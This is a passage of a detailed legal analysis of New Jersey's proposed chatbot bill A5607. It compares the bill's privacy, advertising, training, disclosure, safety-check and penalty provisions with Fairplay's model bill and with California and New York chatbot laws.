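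The rule wouldn't stop a companion chatbot from remembering what an adult user tells it, because the rule exempts input data. The model bill defines input data as anything a user provides to a chatbot and doesn't limit it to the current conversation, so the chatbot could keep using what she confided months ago. Article 48 will forbid this for minors in New York from January 2027. But if the company inferred that she was probably depressed, it would need both her request and her consent to use that inference, because the model bill counts inferences as personal data.

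This rule would cause more trouble for ordinary business bots than for companion apps. When a customer asks a shoe shop's bot where her boots are, the bot needs the shop's record of her order. She has made an express request and the record is necessary to answer it, but the shop would still have to get her affirmative consent before the bot looked up the record.

### What counts as affirmative consent

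The official statement uses the term "affirmative consent" without defining it. The model bill defines it as a clear act by which a user freely agrees to something specific. The company must request consent separately from other terms and describe in plain language what it wants to do. It must make the request available in every language it offers the chatbot in. The option to refuse must be at least as prominent as the option to agree and take no more steps.

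Accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up or continuing to use the chatbot doesn't count as consent. Consent is also invalid if a company obtains it through a misleading statement or a manipulative design. The shoe shop could comply by showing a small window with the question "May we look up your orders to answer your questions?" above two buttons of the same size. Because consent can cover a "practice" as well as a single act, the shop might have to ask each customer only once.

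New Jersey companies already know a similar standard for consent. The definition of consent in *NJ A1971*, the Assembly version of the state's general privacy act, also begins with "a clear affirmative act".

### Advertisements

The model bill bars a provider from processing a chat log to decide whether to show the user an advertisement, which product to advertise, or how to customise the advertisement, even with the user's consent. The company would break this rule if it showed the woman in Trenton a mattress advertisement because she had mentioned her insomnia. It could still show everyone the same advertisement, or choose one based on the town in her account details, because the rule covers only chat logs.

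California's Adam's Law is less strict about advertising, since it will allow some ads based on what a child says during the session. If A5607 follows the model bill, it would protect adults in New Jersey from advertising more strictly than California will protect children.

The model bill's ban also applies outside the chat window. The model bill cites Meta as a company that has already begun to use chats for targeted advertising. Under the ban, Meta could not use a conversation with its chatbot to choose advertisements on Instagram.

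However, the model bill defines an advertisement as something displayed in exchange for money or other value passed between the provider and a brand. The shoe shop's bot could therefore recommend the shop's own boots, but a general-purpose chatbot would be showing an advertisement if it recommended a mattress because the manufacturer had paid for the mention.

### Training

Under the model bill, a provider would need an adult's affirmative consent to use their conversations to improve its models. It could not train on the chats or personal data of anyone it knew, or should have known, was under 18, even with a parent's consent. Giella confirms that A5607 would restrict training on chat logs and the use of children's data, but does not give these details.

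Removing names from the logs probably would not exempt a company from the rule. The model bill excludes de-identified information from its definition of personal data, but not from its definition of a chat log. A company could argue that a conversation with every identifying detail removed is no longer "a user's" chat log, and a court might accept that.

The model bill's definition of training excludes tests for risks to users and changes that address risks the provider has identified. If a company found that its chatbot responded badly to suicidal users, it could use real conversations to correct the problem without asking those users first. The exception is sensible but broad, since a company could describe many ordinary improvements as making the chatbot safer.

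A5607 would also prohibit retaliation against users who refuse to consent to training. The model bill's examples of retaliation are denying service, charging a different price and providing lower quality. A company therefore couldn't offer a free version to people who let it train on their chats and charge everyone else $20 a month. It could still limit the free version the same way for everyone.

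For children, a separate rule may have a larger effect than the training ban. Under the model bill, a provider can't process a child's chat log or personal data without a parent's affirmative consent, and processing includes use and storage. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so the rule amounts to a parental permission requirement. Each state can choose whether the rule applies to users under 13 or under 18, and the official statement on A5607 doesn't specify which. If the sponsors chose 13, the rule would add fairly little to federal law, which already requires parental consent before many online services collect data from children that young. A 17-year-old would need a parent's permission to get a chatbot's help with an essay if the sponsors chose 18.

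### Profiling and sale

A5607 would stop a provider from using a classification of a user's "personality or behavioral characteristics" beyond what is needed to fulfill an express request. For example, a provider could give a personality test to a user who asked for one, but couldn't label her an impulsive late-night shopper for its own purposes.

This wording follows the January model bill. Fairplay's June version replaced profiling with "emotional profiling", which covers a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities. The June text would allow the "impulsive shopper" label unless it revealed an emotional vulnerability. The January text clearly covers that label, but a company might argue that "lonely since her separation" describes a user's feelings, not her personality or behaviour. Both versions allow processing for user safety, so a company could still detect signs that a user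 was suicidal.

A5607 would also ban the sale of chat logs. The model bill defines a sale as any exchange for something valuable, not just money. It lets a provider pass data to a contractor that processes it on the provider's behalf. The ban covers only chat logs, so selling a user's email address would fall under New Jersey's general privacy act.

### Storage, download and deletion

The company would have to delete the log after two years, unless another law required the company to keep it. That limit is much stricter than the model bill's, which was ten years in the January version and five in the June version.

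The limit would apply even if the user wanted the company to keep the log. The official statement lists no exception for someone who uses a companion chatbot as a diary or has spent three years writing a novel with an assistant. The limit might also affect the chatbot's memory, because the model bill's definition of a chat log includes any "record" of what a user entered. If a chatbot stored a user's mention of a peanut allergy, the company might have to erase it two years later.

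The shorter period can also make it harder for people injured by chatbots to prove their case, because a log is often the best evidence of what a chatbot told someone. New Jersey generally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury, but for a child that period usually starts at 18. A girl injured at 12 could sue until she turned 20, but the company might have deleted her log when she was 14. The model bill's original ten-year period would have covered the whole time she had to sue. Adam's Law partly addresses this problem with its rule on preserving records after a child's death or serious self-harm.

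Users could protect themselves by downloading their logs, which A5607 would let them do at any time and without retaliation. According to the official statement, providers would have to "retain" logs in a portable format and make them available. Read literally, this requirement could force a company to store conversations it now deletes at once. The model bill gives users access only to logs that a provider "has retained". New Jersey's sponsors probably meant the same, but the legislature should make it explicit.

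While it held the logs, the company would have to run a data security programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. These might be limits on which employees can read chats, encryption, and locks on the server rooms. The safeguards would have to be proportionate to the amount and nature of the data, so a company that stored millions of intimate chats would have to do more than the shoe shop. The model bill would also require providers to publish the written programme on their websites.

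### Would the police need a warrant?

Both versions of the model bill forbid government bodies from compelling access to chat logs without a wiretap warrant, which is harder to obtain than an ordinary search warrant. Judges generally grant wiretap warrants only in investigations of certain serious crimes, and only if other methods have failed or seem unlikely to work.

The official statement on A5607 doesn't mention this rule, and neither does Giella. The sponsors probably dropped the rule, since the statement covers the rest of the model bill's privacy section fairly thoroughly. But the statement may also omit it because it would bind the government, while the statement focuses on the duties of chatbot providers.

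There is a practical reason to drop the wiretap warrant requirement. The attorney general would enforce A5607 and might need chat logs to prove that a company had used them for advertising. A wiretap warrant is for criminal cases and would be nearly useless there. But the sponsors could have solved that problem with an exception for enforcing the bill itself. Without any rule, access to a New Jersey user's log would depend on existing federal and state law, written mostly for telephone calls and email.

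### What the companion chatbot laws cover

Neither of the two laws in force has a close equivalent to New Jersey's rules on chat logs and personal data. California's SB 243 keeps users' personal information out of the annual reports that operators send the state, but it doesn't limit what operators do with conversations. New York's Article 47 has no privacy rules. This is not unusual, since privacy isn't among the four common themes that Tobey and colleagues found in the twelve companion chatbot laws: disclosure, protection of minors, crisis protocols and false claims to be a licensed professional.

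The signed laws do more than A5607, but they protect only minors, except for Article 48's requirement that companies delete data from age checks. Bloomberg Government reported in June that the bill behind Article 48 would stop platforms from retaining minors' data. The signed text is weaker because it limits the use of information about minors' personal matters but not its storage. In California, Adam's Law will limit memory by default and ban the sale of children's data starting in July 2027.

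Other states' bills come closer to A5607. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), privacy proposals in chatbot bills range from data minimisation and encryption to bans on selling chat logs or using them for advertising. Bills in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont would restrict training data. New Jersey's bill is unusual in combining nearly all of these rules.

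### What general privacy laws already cover

A chat log is usually personal data, and each of the three states has a broader privacy law that may apply to it. The difference between the states is therefore smaller than it looks from their chatbot laws alone.

New Jersey's data privacy law, *P.L. 2023, Chapter 266* (New Jersey Legislature, 2024), took effect in January 2025. It covers companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if they make money from selling data. Residents can see, correct, delete and download their data. They can also opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling used in important decisions, such as those on loans or jobs. *Governor Murphy Signs Legislation Protecting Consumer Data* (State of New Jersey, 2024) also describes a right to opt out of data collection, which is broader than the right in the act.

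National Law Review explains that consumers must actively choose to opt out, and that even a browser tool that sends an opt-out signal can't have it switched on by default. For chat logs, A5607 would instead ban some uses and require consent for others.

The existing act already requires a company to obtain consent before processing information about a person's physical or mental health condition, which it treats as sensitive. This may cover what the woman in Trenton wrote about her insomnia, but it would not cover a request for a lasagne recipe.

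The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents similar rights to see, delete and correct their data and to opt out of its sale. Large companies, and others that deal heavily in personal data, must not keep it longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. They need consent before selling the data of users under 16, and a parent must give that consent if the child is under 13.

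New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, protects only minors. An online service that is aimed mainly at minors, or that knows a user is between 13 and 17, may process the user's data only with the user's informed consent or when strictly necessary for certain purposes. Those purposes do not include advertising or research and development, so a company would probably need a 15-year-old's consent to train a model on her chats. For children under 13, the act relies on federal parental consent rules. New York has no general law that gives adults similar control over their data.

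The table compares these laws with A5607. Its entries on advertising and training assume that A5607 kept the model bill's wording.

| Use of a chat log | A5607 (proposed) | New Jersey's privacy act (in force) | California Consumer Privacy Act (in force) | New York's Child Data Protection Act (in force, minors only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing advertisements on the company's own services | Banned | Generally allowed; consent needed for sensitive data | Generally allowed | Consent needed from ages 13 to 17 |
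| Training a model | Adults must consent; banned for minors | Generally allowed if disclosed; consent needed for sensitive data | Generally allowed if disclosed | Consent probably needed from ages 13 to 17 |
| Sale | Banned | Adults can opt out; consent needed from ages 13 to 16 | Adults can opt out; consent needed under 16 | Consent needed from ages 13 to 17 |
| Retention | Two years | No fixed limit | As long as reasonably necessary | No fixed limit, but only for permitted purposes |
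| Deletion at the user's request | No such right in the official statement | Yes | Yes | No general right |

For adults, A5607's biggest change would be to advertising. In New Jersey and California, the right to opt out of targeted advertising covers data that companies gather across other businesses' websites and apps. It largely doesn't cover a chatbot company's use of its own users' conversations to choose advertisements in its own app. A5607's fixed retention period and its consent rule for training would also be new in all three states. Its ban on data sales and its right to download logs would add less, since many users can already opt out of sales and request their data.

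A5607 would also apply to smaller companies. The official statement mentions no minimum size, so a start-up with 2,000 users would have to follow the same rules as OpenAI. The bill may also protect employees who use a chatbot at work, whom New Jersey's privacy act excludes.

### Could the bill lead to more monitoring?

The headline of Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?*, which EPIC reposted in part on 4 November, raises the possibility that accountability will reduce users' privacy. A5607 has many privacy rules, but it would also make companies pay for injuries, which would give them a reason to watch for injuries.

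Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* warns that a federal bill would lead companies to collect data from all users to avoid liability, and to verify ages and family relationships with government identification or biometric data such as face scans. It says that storing identity data would expose children to identity theft and surveillance, and that adults would have to hand over sensitive documents to use a chatbot. Penalties under the federal bill could exceed $50,000 per violation, against $5,000 under A5607, so penalties alone would put less pressure on companies in New Jersey to collect this data.

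The official statement on A5607 doesn't mention any duty to check ages. Under the model bill, a provider has to act on what it should know from "objective circumstances", such as a user's questions about eighth-grade homework. It could comply with the training ban without checking ages by not training on data from users who might be minors. The parental consent rule is harder to follow without age checks, because a company has to decide which users are children and whether the person who gives permission is really a parent. If New Jersey set the age at 18, many companies would probably introduce age checks for everyone.

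In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification ineffective in social media laws and criticises chatbot bills for copying it. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against specific documented harms. The criticism applies more directly to Adam's Law and Article 48, which both rely on age checks, than to A5607.

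The more likely result is that companies will monitor conversations. A company liable for a user's injury would want to scan chats for signs of danger and keep the logs for the full two years in case it needed them in court. The model bill permits such scanning because safety processing doesn't count as profiling.

Supporters answer that companies already collect the conversations and use them for profit. EPIC's Kara Williams told the Assembly committee that the bill would limit providers' ability "to continue exploiting users' personal data". EPIC also defends the liability rules by arguing that major chatbot companies "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits", as quoted by Reclaim the Net. The supporters' reply is good on advertising and sales, but it doesn't address monitoring. A5607 would probably lead companies to read more conversations for safety and make less money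 from them.

### Effects on personalisation and training

Some useful features depend on data that users never type into a chatbot. An assistant connected to a man's email could see that his flight is delayed and tell him to leave home later. Under A5607, he would have to request and consent to this. A standing instruction such as "warn me about travel problems" might count as an express request, in which case he would lose little. Without one, the assistant could not volunteer the warning, even if he would have wanted it.

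The consent requirement would harm training more if most users refused, as people often do when refusing is as easy as agreeing. Companies would lose ordinary conversations from New Jersey, and the users who agreed might not be typical. A ban on discounts would also stop people who don't mind sharing their chats from paying less in return.

New Jersey has only about 3% of the country's population, so the direct loss of training data would be small, though it could grow if the rules spread. Ross Barnes, the consultant whom Giella interviewed, expects other states to follow and companies to "build to the strictest standard rather than run fifty versions". But he was talking about product rules, where one safer design can serve every state. Switching off training for users in one state is much cheaper than building a second chatbot, and companies would have good reason to limit the change to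 that state because conversations are valuable to them.

When the three groups published the model bill in January, EPIC argued that the bill's "bright lines" would give responsible companies certainty. The advertising ban is a bright line, because a company can easily tell whether it uses chats to choose advertisements. The rules on outside data are less clear. A company would have to judge for each request which data was necessary and whether the user had really asked for it.

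## Disclosure, professional advice and safety checks under New Jersey's bill

A5607 would also regulate what providers may imply about a chatbot's qualifications and how often they must check it for danger. The official statement that Pizarro reproduced says the bill sets "content and data privacy requirements", but the statement lists no obvious content rule. Giella reports a content rule that would bar providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice. Neither source mentions a notice that the chatbot is not human or a protocol for users who talk about suicide. The laws in force in California and New York require both in some form.

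### Posing as a doctor or a lawyer

The professional-advice rule probably comes from the January model bill by Fairplay and its partners. That bill forbids "any term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed professional provided or endorsed a chatbot's output, or that the output is equivalent to a professional's. It names health professionals, lawyers, accountants and financial planners, and each state can add other licensed occupations. The ban covers advertising and the interface as well as the replies, so an app with a character called "Dr. Lena, therapist" would break it regardless of what the character writes.

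A chatbot could still discuss medicine. Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks whether he can take a decongestant, and consider three possible replies:

- "Some decongestants raise blood pressure. A pharmacist can tell you which ones are safer." The model bill allows this. It is medical information, and nothing in it implies a licence.
- "Speaking as a doctor, I'd avoid decongestants." The model bill bans this, even though the advice is sensible.
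- "Your readings are too high. Double your tablets and take the decongestant at night." The model bill probably allows this, because no word in it refers to a professional. A lawyer for the man could argue that a personal instruction about dosage implies a doctor's judgement, but the rule is about how a provider describes the output, and this reply doesn't describe itself at all.

The rule is therefore least likely to apply to the most dangerous reply. If the man followed that reply and was injured, he would have to rely on A5607's liability clause.

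The rule also has no exception for true statements. If a hospital's doctors checked every answer its chatbot gave about knee surgery, the hospital still couldn't tell patients so, because that would imply a professional's endorsement. The model bill also prohibits any claim that a chat is confidential. That makes sense for a chatbot that promises the confidentiality a lawyer would, since a court could order the company to hand over the conversation. But it would also stop a company with unusually good privacy protections from calling its service confidential. Giella only summarizes New Jersey's version, which may be less strict on these points.

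Many states have dealt with mental health first. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. California is not on the list, so Governor Newsom may have vetoed SB 903, the bill on psychotherapy through companion chatbots.

New Jersey also has a narrower bill pending, A799, which the law firm Dechert lists among bills on how AI systems present themselves in mental health. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, what appears to be the same bill would bar anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising that the system can act as a licensed mental health professional. Unlike A5607, it would not cover imitation of lawyers or accountants.

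Another New Jersey bill, A4731, would require the state's licensing boards to adopt policies on how the professionals they license use generative AI, according to O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), a law firm's guide to five pending bills. A nurse who drafted patient notes with a chatbot, for example, would have to follow her board's policy. The bill wouldn't restrict chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

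### New York's S7263

A pending New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable for certain "substantive" professional responses. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in April 2025, according to PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor threatening AI providers* (2026). The bill defines a chatbot as almost any AI system that simulates human conversation, but exempts basic tools such as calculators and spellcheckers, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Unlike New York's two companion laws, it would apply regardless of whether the chatbot simulates a relationship or the user is a minor.

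The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes S7263 as extending New York's longstanding restrictions on professional practice to AI systems that can mimic professional judgement at scale. On that reading, the bill would probably cover the reply telling the man to double his tablets, since an unlicensed person who gave that instruction might be practising medicine. It would probably not cover the suggestion to ask a pharmacist.

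The bill would require the company behind a chatbot to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but Dechert notes that this notice would not protect the company from liability. Users could also sue the company themselves. Holland & Knight sees this as the main change, because state regulators would no longer have primary control over enforcement.

S7263 deals with dangerous advice more directly than A5607's professional-advice rule, but it has a greater downside for users. The word "substantive" is vague, so a cautious company might make its chatbot refuse any detailed question about a symptom or an eviction notice. This would most hurt people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer. A5607 would leave the information available and make the company pay if the information injured someone.

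New York has probably not adopted S7263. PPC Land expected an imminent vote when the bill appeared on the Senate's floor calendar in late February 2026. The bill reached third reading, the last stage before a vote, on 4 March, according to Dechert, and there is no report of a vote since. StateScoop described it as part of a package that also included a measure on unsafe chatbot features for minors. That measure appears to be the bill that became Article 48, so the governor seems to have signed it while S7263, which covers professional advice, stalled. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

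### A notice that the chatbot isn't human

The January model bill would require a provider to tell users they are interacting with a chatbot before the chatbot's first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether it is a real person. Someone who chatted from eight until just before noon would see four notices under the model bill, compared with two under Article 47's three-hour rule.

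The notice must be in the language of the conversation and accessible to users with disabilities. Its text must be at least as large as any other text on the same interface. Taken literally, this rule would require a shop with a large "SALE" banner above its chat window to display the notice in text at least as large as the banner's.

A5607 probably doesn't require an hourly notice to every user. The official statement describes other duties in the bill in some detail but doesn't mention such a notice, which would be a strange omission if the bill required one. Giella doesn't mention a notice either. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the statement also omits the professional-advice rule, which Giella does list.

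The sponsors may have dropped the notice because other New Jersey bills already deal with it. A4732, Sweeney's bill on AI companions, closely follows Article 47. In the text on LegiScan, the definition of an AI companion is nearly the same, and so is the three-hour interval between notices.

The shoe shop's bot would fall under A4730 instead. O'Toole Scrivo says this bill applies to any business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers in a way that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human. The business would have to give one notice at the beginning. The firm suggests that A4730 may matter more to private businesses than any of the other four bills in its guide, because failing to give the notice would count as consumer fraud.

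If A5607 passed without a notice and the other two bills failed, New Jersey would have weaker disclosure rules for companion chatbots than California or New York.

### Monthly checks for risks to users

The official statement is clearer about safety checks. Every month, a provider would have to assess its chatbot for risks of harm to users. It would also have to mitigate those risks under rules written by the state's attorney general, and publish "certain information" about the chatbot on its website.

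The statement doesn't describe what an assessment involves. A provider might send its chatbot several hundred scripted messages from imaginary users in distress and count the dangerous replies, or it might review a sample of real conversations. Under the January model bill, the attorney general would describe the risks and choose the metrics, and A5607 probably gives the attorney general the same role.

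Under California's Adam's Law, the assessment will come before release, which can keep a dangerous product from reaching children. A5607's checks are monthly, so a provider could release a new version the day after a check and let people use it for weeks before checking it.

Regular checks can catch some harms that appear only after months of use. A test before release is unlikely to find that lonely users are gradually giving up their friends. Monthly checks would also help when a chatbot changes even though the business offering it hasn't released a new version. If an AI developer updated the model behind the shoe shop's bot, the shop might first notice a problem at its next assessment.

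The shop might struggle to do that assessment, however, because it has no expertise in testing language models. It would probably have to buy the assessment from the firm that built the bot. The attorney general could reduce the burden by writing simpler tests for chatbots that do little more than track orders.

### What the attorney general would decide

California's legislature wrote much of the content of its assessments into Adam's Law, while New Jersey's bill would leave most of that content to the attorney general. Without rules from the attorney general, a provider could hardly break the duty to mitigate, because the statement ties that duty to the rules. The duty to assess might still apply, but a provider could choose an easy test and report that it had passed.

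Neither the statement nor the model bill sets a deadline for the rules. A4731, the bill on licensed professionals, would give a state official six months to write a model policy and allow emergency rules outside the ordinary timetable. A5607 could include a similar clause.

The attorney general would probably also decide what providers publish. The January model bill requires monthly updates, while the statement on A5607 gives no interval. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's Article 47 doesn't require companies to report anything. The reports under California's SB 243 will leave out user numbers. New Jersey could ask for user numbers and test results. If its rule is vague, companies might publish only general assurances about their commitment to safety.

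### What the June model bill added

By June 2026 the authors of the model bill had rewritten its section on safety checks. Fairplay and its partners replaced the general phrase "risks of harm" with three kinds of risk:

- "Covered harms", meaning a user's death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent medical treatment.
- Emotional dependence, where a user relies on the chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection. Signs include distress at the thought of losing access to it.
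- Compulsive usage, where persistent use significantly affects a major part of life, such as sleep, work or friendships.

A provider would have to assess its chatbot for all three and publish information about the assessment at least quarterly. If the provider knew or should have known that a user was under 18, it would have to disable any feature that created an unreasonable risk of any of the three. For example, if assessments linked a character's pleas not to log off with compulsive use among teenagers, the provider would have to turn the pleas off for minors.

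The January version required providers to mitigate risks to all users. The June version requires them to assess risks to adults but no longer to reduce those risks, although the attorney general could still add general rules. A5607 appears to follow the January version, with its monthly checks and its duty to mitigate "any risks of harm".

| | A5607 (proposed) | June model bill (template only) | Adam's Law (signed; assessments from 1 July 2027) |
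|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must assess | Monthly | No interval in the text; information published at least quarterly | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Users covered | Everyone | Everyone | Children |
| Risks | Risks of harm to users, probably defined by the attorney general | Covered harms, emotional dependence and compulsive usage | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm; serious privacy intrusions; unlawful discrimination |
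| What it must do about them | Mitigate them under the attorney general's rules | Disable risky features for minors | Take reasonable steps to reduce them |

New Jersey's legislators could combine the two versions by keeping the duty to protect adults and adding the June definitions. That would leave the attorney general less to decide. Companies would also have to look for signs of dependence in what people write, which would mean reading more conversations.

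### No protocol for users in crisis

SB 243 and Article 47 require crisis protocols, but the official statement on A5607 and both versions of the model bill contain no equivalent requirement. If a user in New Jersey told a companion chatbot that they wanted to die, the chatbot could reply without giving a hotline number and break none of the rules in the statement.

The liability clause would give the company a reason to offer crisis referrals anyway. If she died, her family could argue that a chatbot with no crisis referral was defective, and the company would struggle to explain why it offered one in New York but not in New Jersey. Companies that operate nationally already need protocols for their companion chatbots and would gain little by switching those protocols off in New Jersey. The omission matters more for a small company that serves only New Jersey, and for general-purpose chatbots,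 which Article 47 probably doesn't cover either.

The attorney general could also list suicide as a risk and require a referral as part of mitigating it. But that choice would be up to the attorney general in office, and a later one could change the rule.

A crisis protocol alone would miss many people in trouble. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, by the research institute Data & Society, calls such protocols useful but objects that companion laws typically put no other limits on chatbot design, apart from special protections for minors. The institute's research shows that chatbots can reinforce detachment from reality, mimic intimacy or escalate distress at any age. A man who comes to believe his neighbours are spying on him may never mention suicide, so nothing would trigger a referral. A5607's monthly checks might catch a chatbot that encouraged such beliefs. Data & Society has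 endorsed the model bill, but its criticism of the companion laws is sound. New Jersey could require both the protocol and the checks.

### Would S4474 fill the gap?

Senator Paul Moriarty's S4474, the bill on safety requirements for AI companion operators, might supply the missing protocol, though its title doesn't specify any requirement. LegiScan lists an identical Assembly version, A5272. FastDemocracy's *A 5272* (2026) records no action on that version after 15 June 2026, when it was introduced and referred to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

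Even if S4474 requires a crisis protocol, it would probably leave out many of the chatbots that A5607 covers. Its title refers only to AI companions. If it defines them as A4732 does, it would apply only to chatbots that ask unprompted emotional questions, which would exclude most general-purpose assistants. The Assembly Appropriations Committee could avoid that problem by adding a crisis referral requirement to A5607, so that the duty applied to any chatbot a suicidal person might turn to.

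## Penalties, lawsuits and limits on state enforcement

California's SB 243 relies mainly on users to enforce duties such as referring suicidal users to a crisis line, New York relies on its attorney general, and New Jersey's A5607 would use both. The measures mostly don't define what counts as one violation, so seemingly modest fixed sums could add up to very large totals. A company that wronged 1,000 users might owe New Jersey $5,000 or $150 million for the same conduct, depending on how violations are counted.

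### Who can sue, and for how much

| Measure | What the state can seek | What users can seek |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (in force) | Names no public enforcer | Anyone with an "injury in fact": a court order, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and legal fees |
| Article 47 (in force) | Attorney general: a court order, up to $15,000 per day for a violation, and other remedies | No right to sue |
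| Adam's Law (signed; most duties from 1 July 2027) | Public prosecutors: civil penalties, put at up to $5,000 (negligent) or $15,000 (intentional) before the final amendments | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent, can sue |
| Article 48 (signed; from 1 January 2027) | Attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation, damages, refunds, surrender of profits, destruction of data and algorithms | No right to sue |
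| A5607 (proposed) | Attorney general: a court order; civil penalty of $5,000 per violation | Users harmed by a breach of "certain provisions": the greater of actual damages or $5,000 per violation, and legal fees |

California's prosecutors can act on violations of SB 243 through the state's Unfair Competition Law, because SB 243's remedies add to those in other laws. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each business practice that breaks another statute. Users who sue under SB 243 have to show an injury in fact, which the law doesn't define. A boy whom a chatbot encouraged to cut himself plainly has one, but a girl who never got her break reminder and logged off anyway probably doesn't.

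New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025), the penalty section of Article 47, lets the state's attorney general sue as soon as there is satisfactory evidence that an operator has broken the law or is about to, even if no one has been injured. The penalties go to the state's suicide prevention fund, so harmed users get none of that money. Under Article 48, the attorney general will also be able to seek damages and refunds, and must run a website for public complaints.

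The most unusual remedy in Article 48 is the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data" and of any algorithm trained on it. It is unclear when this would apply, because Article 48 mostly regulates chatbots' behavior and places few limits on data collection. The clearest case would be a company that trained a model on face scans it had kept from its age checks. A bolder attorney general might argue that a company also unlawfully obtained what a child confided if its chatbot used a banned feature to draw it out, such as pretending to be lonely. If a court agreed, a company that had trained its main model on those chats could have to destroy the model, which would harm the company far more than paying $25,000.

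Article 48 also bars a company from using its terms of use to waive its liability or shift it to the user, according to the New York State Senate text. If a group of companies arranged its structure to avoid liability, a court must hold the affiliates jointly responsible when the structure would otherwise frustrate the law.

The penalty amounts for Adam's Law are the least certain. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version listed penalties "per affected child" for each violation, while another listed them per violation without mentioning the number of children. Both also listed punitive damages. GovBuddy's summary, checked five days after the governor signed the law, confirms that public prosecutors and families can sue but gives no amounts.

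A5607's penalty would be lower than Article 48's but apparently less flexible. Both New York laws allow penalties of "up to" a set amount, so a judge can choose a small one for a minor lapse. Under A5607, according to the official statement that Pizarro reproduced, a provider would be liable "in the amount of $5,000 for each violation".

### Which breaches users could sue over in New Jersey

The statement doesn't specify which "certain provisions" users could sue over. The January model bill from Fairplay and its partners lets users sue over its sections on privacy and data security and on disclosure, including the ban on posing as a licensed professional, but only public officials can enforce the monthly safety checks. New Jersey's sponsors probably kept this division, since the statement's wording fits it. The bill's separate liability clause would cover injuries from the chatbot itself.

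It matters more to users whether they could sue over a breach alone. If the woman in Trenton saw a mattress advertisement chosen from her messages about insomnia, ignored it and lost nothing, she could still collect $5,000 under the model bill, which declares that a violation of its privacy or disclosure section "constitutes an injury in fact to a user". A5607's statement gives the right to sue to a user "who has been harmed by a violation", which could mean the same thing or could require her to show some harm besides the breach.

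A court could read the $5,000 minimum as a sign that the legislature wanted to help people like her, because privacy breaches rarely cause measurable losses. But the minimum would also help someone with a real but small loss. If the sponsors dropped the model bill's sentence about injury, a company would argue that they did so deliberately, and the privacy rules would be much harder to enforce through private lawsuits.

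The model bill also allows punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations, and it lets district attorneys and municipalities sue as well as the attorney general. Neither provision appears in the statement on A5607.

### What 1,000 affected users could cost

The table shows what a company could owe if it broke one rule every day for 30 days and each breach affected the same 1,000 users. The breach might be a missing reminder under SB 243 or an advertisement chosen based on a chat log under A5607. The calculations use the highest penalty available. They assume that the users are minors where the law protects only minors, that everyone who can sue does so and wins, and that nobody's actual losses exceed the fixed sum.

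| Claim | One violation in total | One violation per user | One violation per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, users' lawsuits | $1 million | $1 million | $30 million |
| Article 47, state penalties | $450,000 | $450 million | $450 million |
| Adam's Law, state penalties for negligence (earlier version, per affected child) | $5 million | $5 million | $150 million |
| Article 48, state penalties | $25,000 | $25 million | $750 million |
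| A5607, state penalties | $5,000 | $5 million | $150 million |
| A5607, users' lawsuits | $5 million | $5 million | $150 million |

The first two columns are the same for users' lawsuits because each user who sues collects at least one minimum payment. A single lawsuit by a state does not multiply the penalty in this way. Article 47's penalty grows daily, so a 30-day failure costs the company $450,000 even if it counts as a single violation. Intentional violations of Adam's Law would triple the figures in its row.

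For most of the measures, the middle column is the most natural reading. Article 48 makes it unlawful to provide a banned feature "to a covered user", and the model bill's privacy rules refer to "a user's chat log", so the unit in both is the user. Violations of Article 47 probably need to be counted in two ways. A missing suicide protocol looks like one violation, because a company either has a protocol or doesn't, but missed notices would be counted per user, because the company owes them to each user. A penalty of $450 million for 1,000 people who didn't get a notice would be absurd, and a judge could avoid it by setting a much lower amount.

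At one violation per user, the company would owe up to $10 million under A5607, half to the state and half to the users. That is ten times the total under SB 243 but less than half the maximum under Article 48. The users' half would probably be smaller, since most people never sue. If 20 of the 1,000 did, they would collect $100,000. The company might have to pay more than that in legal fees, and the prospect of those fees would persuade a lawyer to take a $5,000 case. A class action, in which a few people sue for everyone, could bring the users' total back towards $5 million.

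EPIC's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, a repost from the site Gadget Review, cites a critic quoted in the ABA Journal who warned that A5607's statutory damages expose companies to outsized litigation risk. The table supports this warning if courts count violations by the day. The warning is much weaker if they count by the user, because $5,000 for misusing someone's private conversations for a month isn't extreme.

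Legislators can settle how violations are counted in several ways. An older New York law on social media companies' terms of service counts them by day. New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies* sets a penalty of up to $15,000 "per violation per day" and lists the failures that put a company in violation for each day they last, such as not posting its terms, regardless of the number of users. The model bill limits each plaintiff to $5,000 in total for all disclosure violations, so a user who wasn't shown 200 hourly notices couldn't claim $1 million. It has no such limit for privacy violations, and the statement on A5607 mentions no limit at all.

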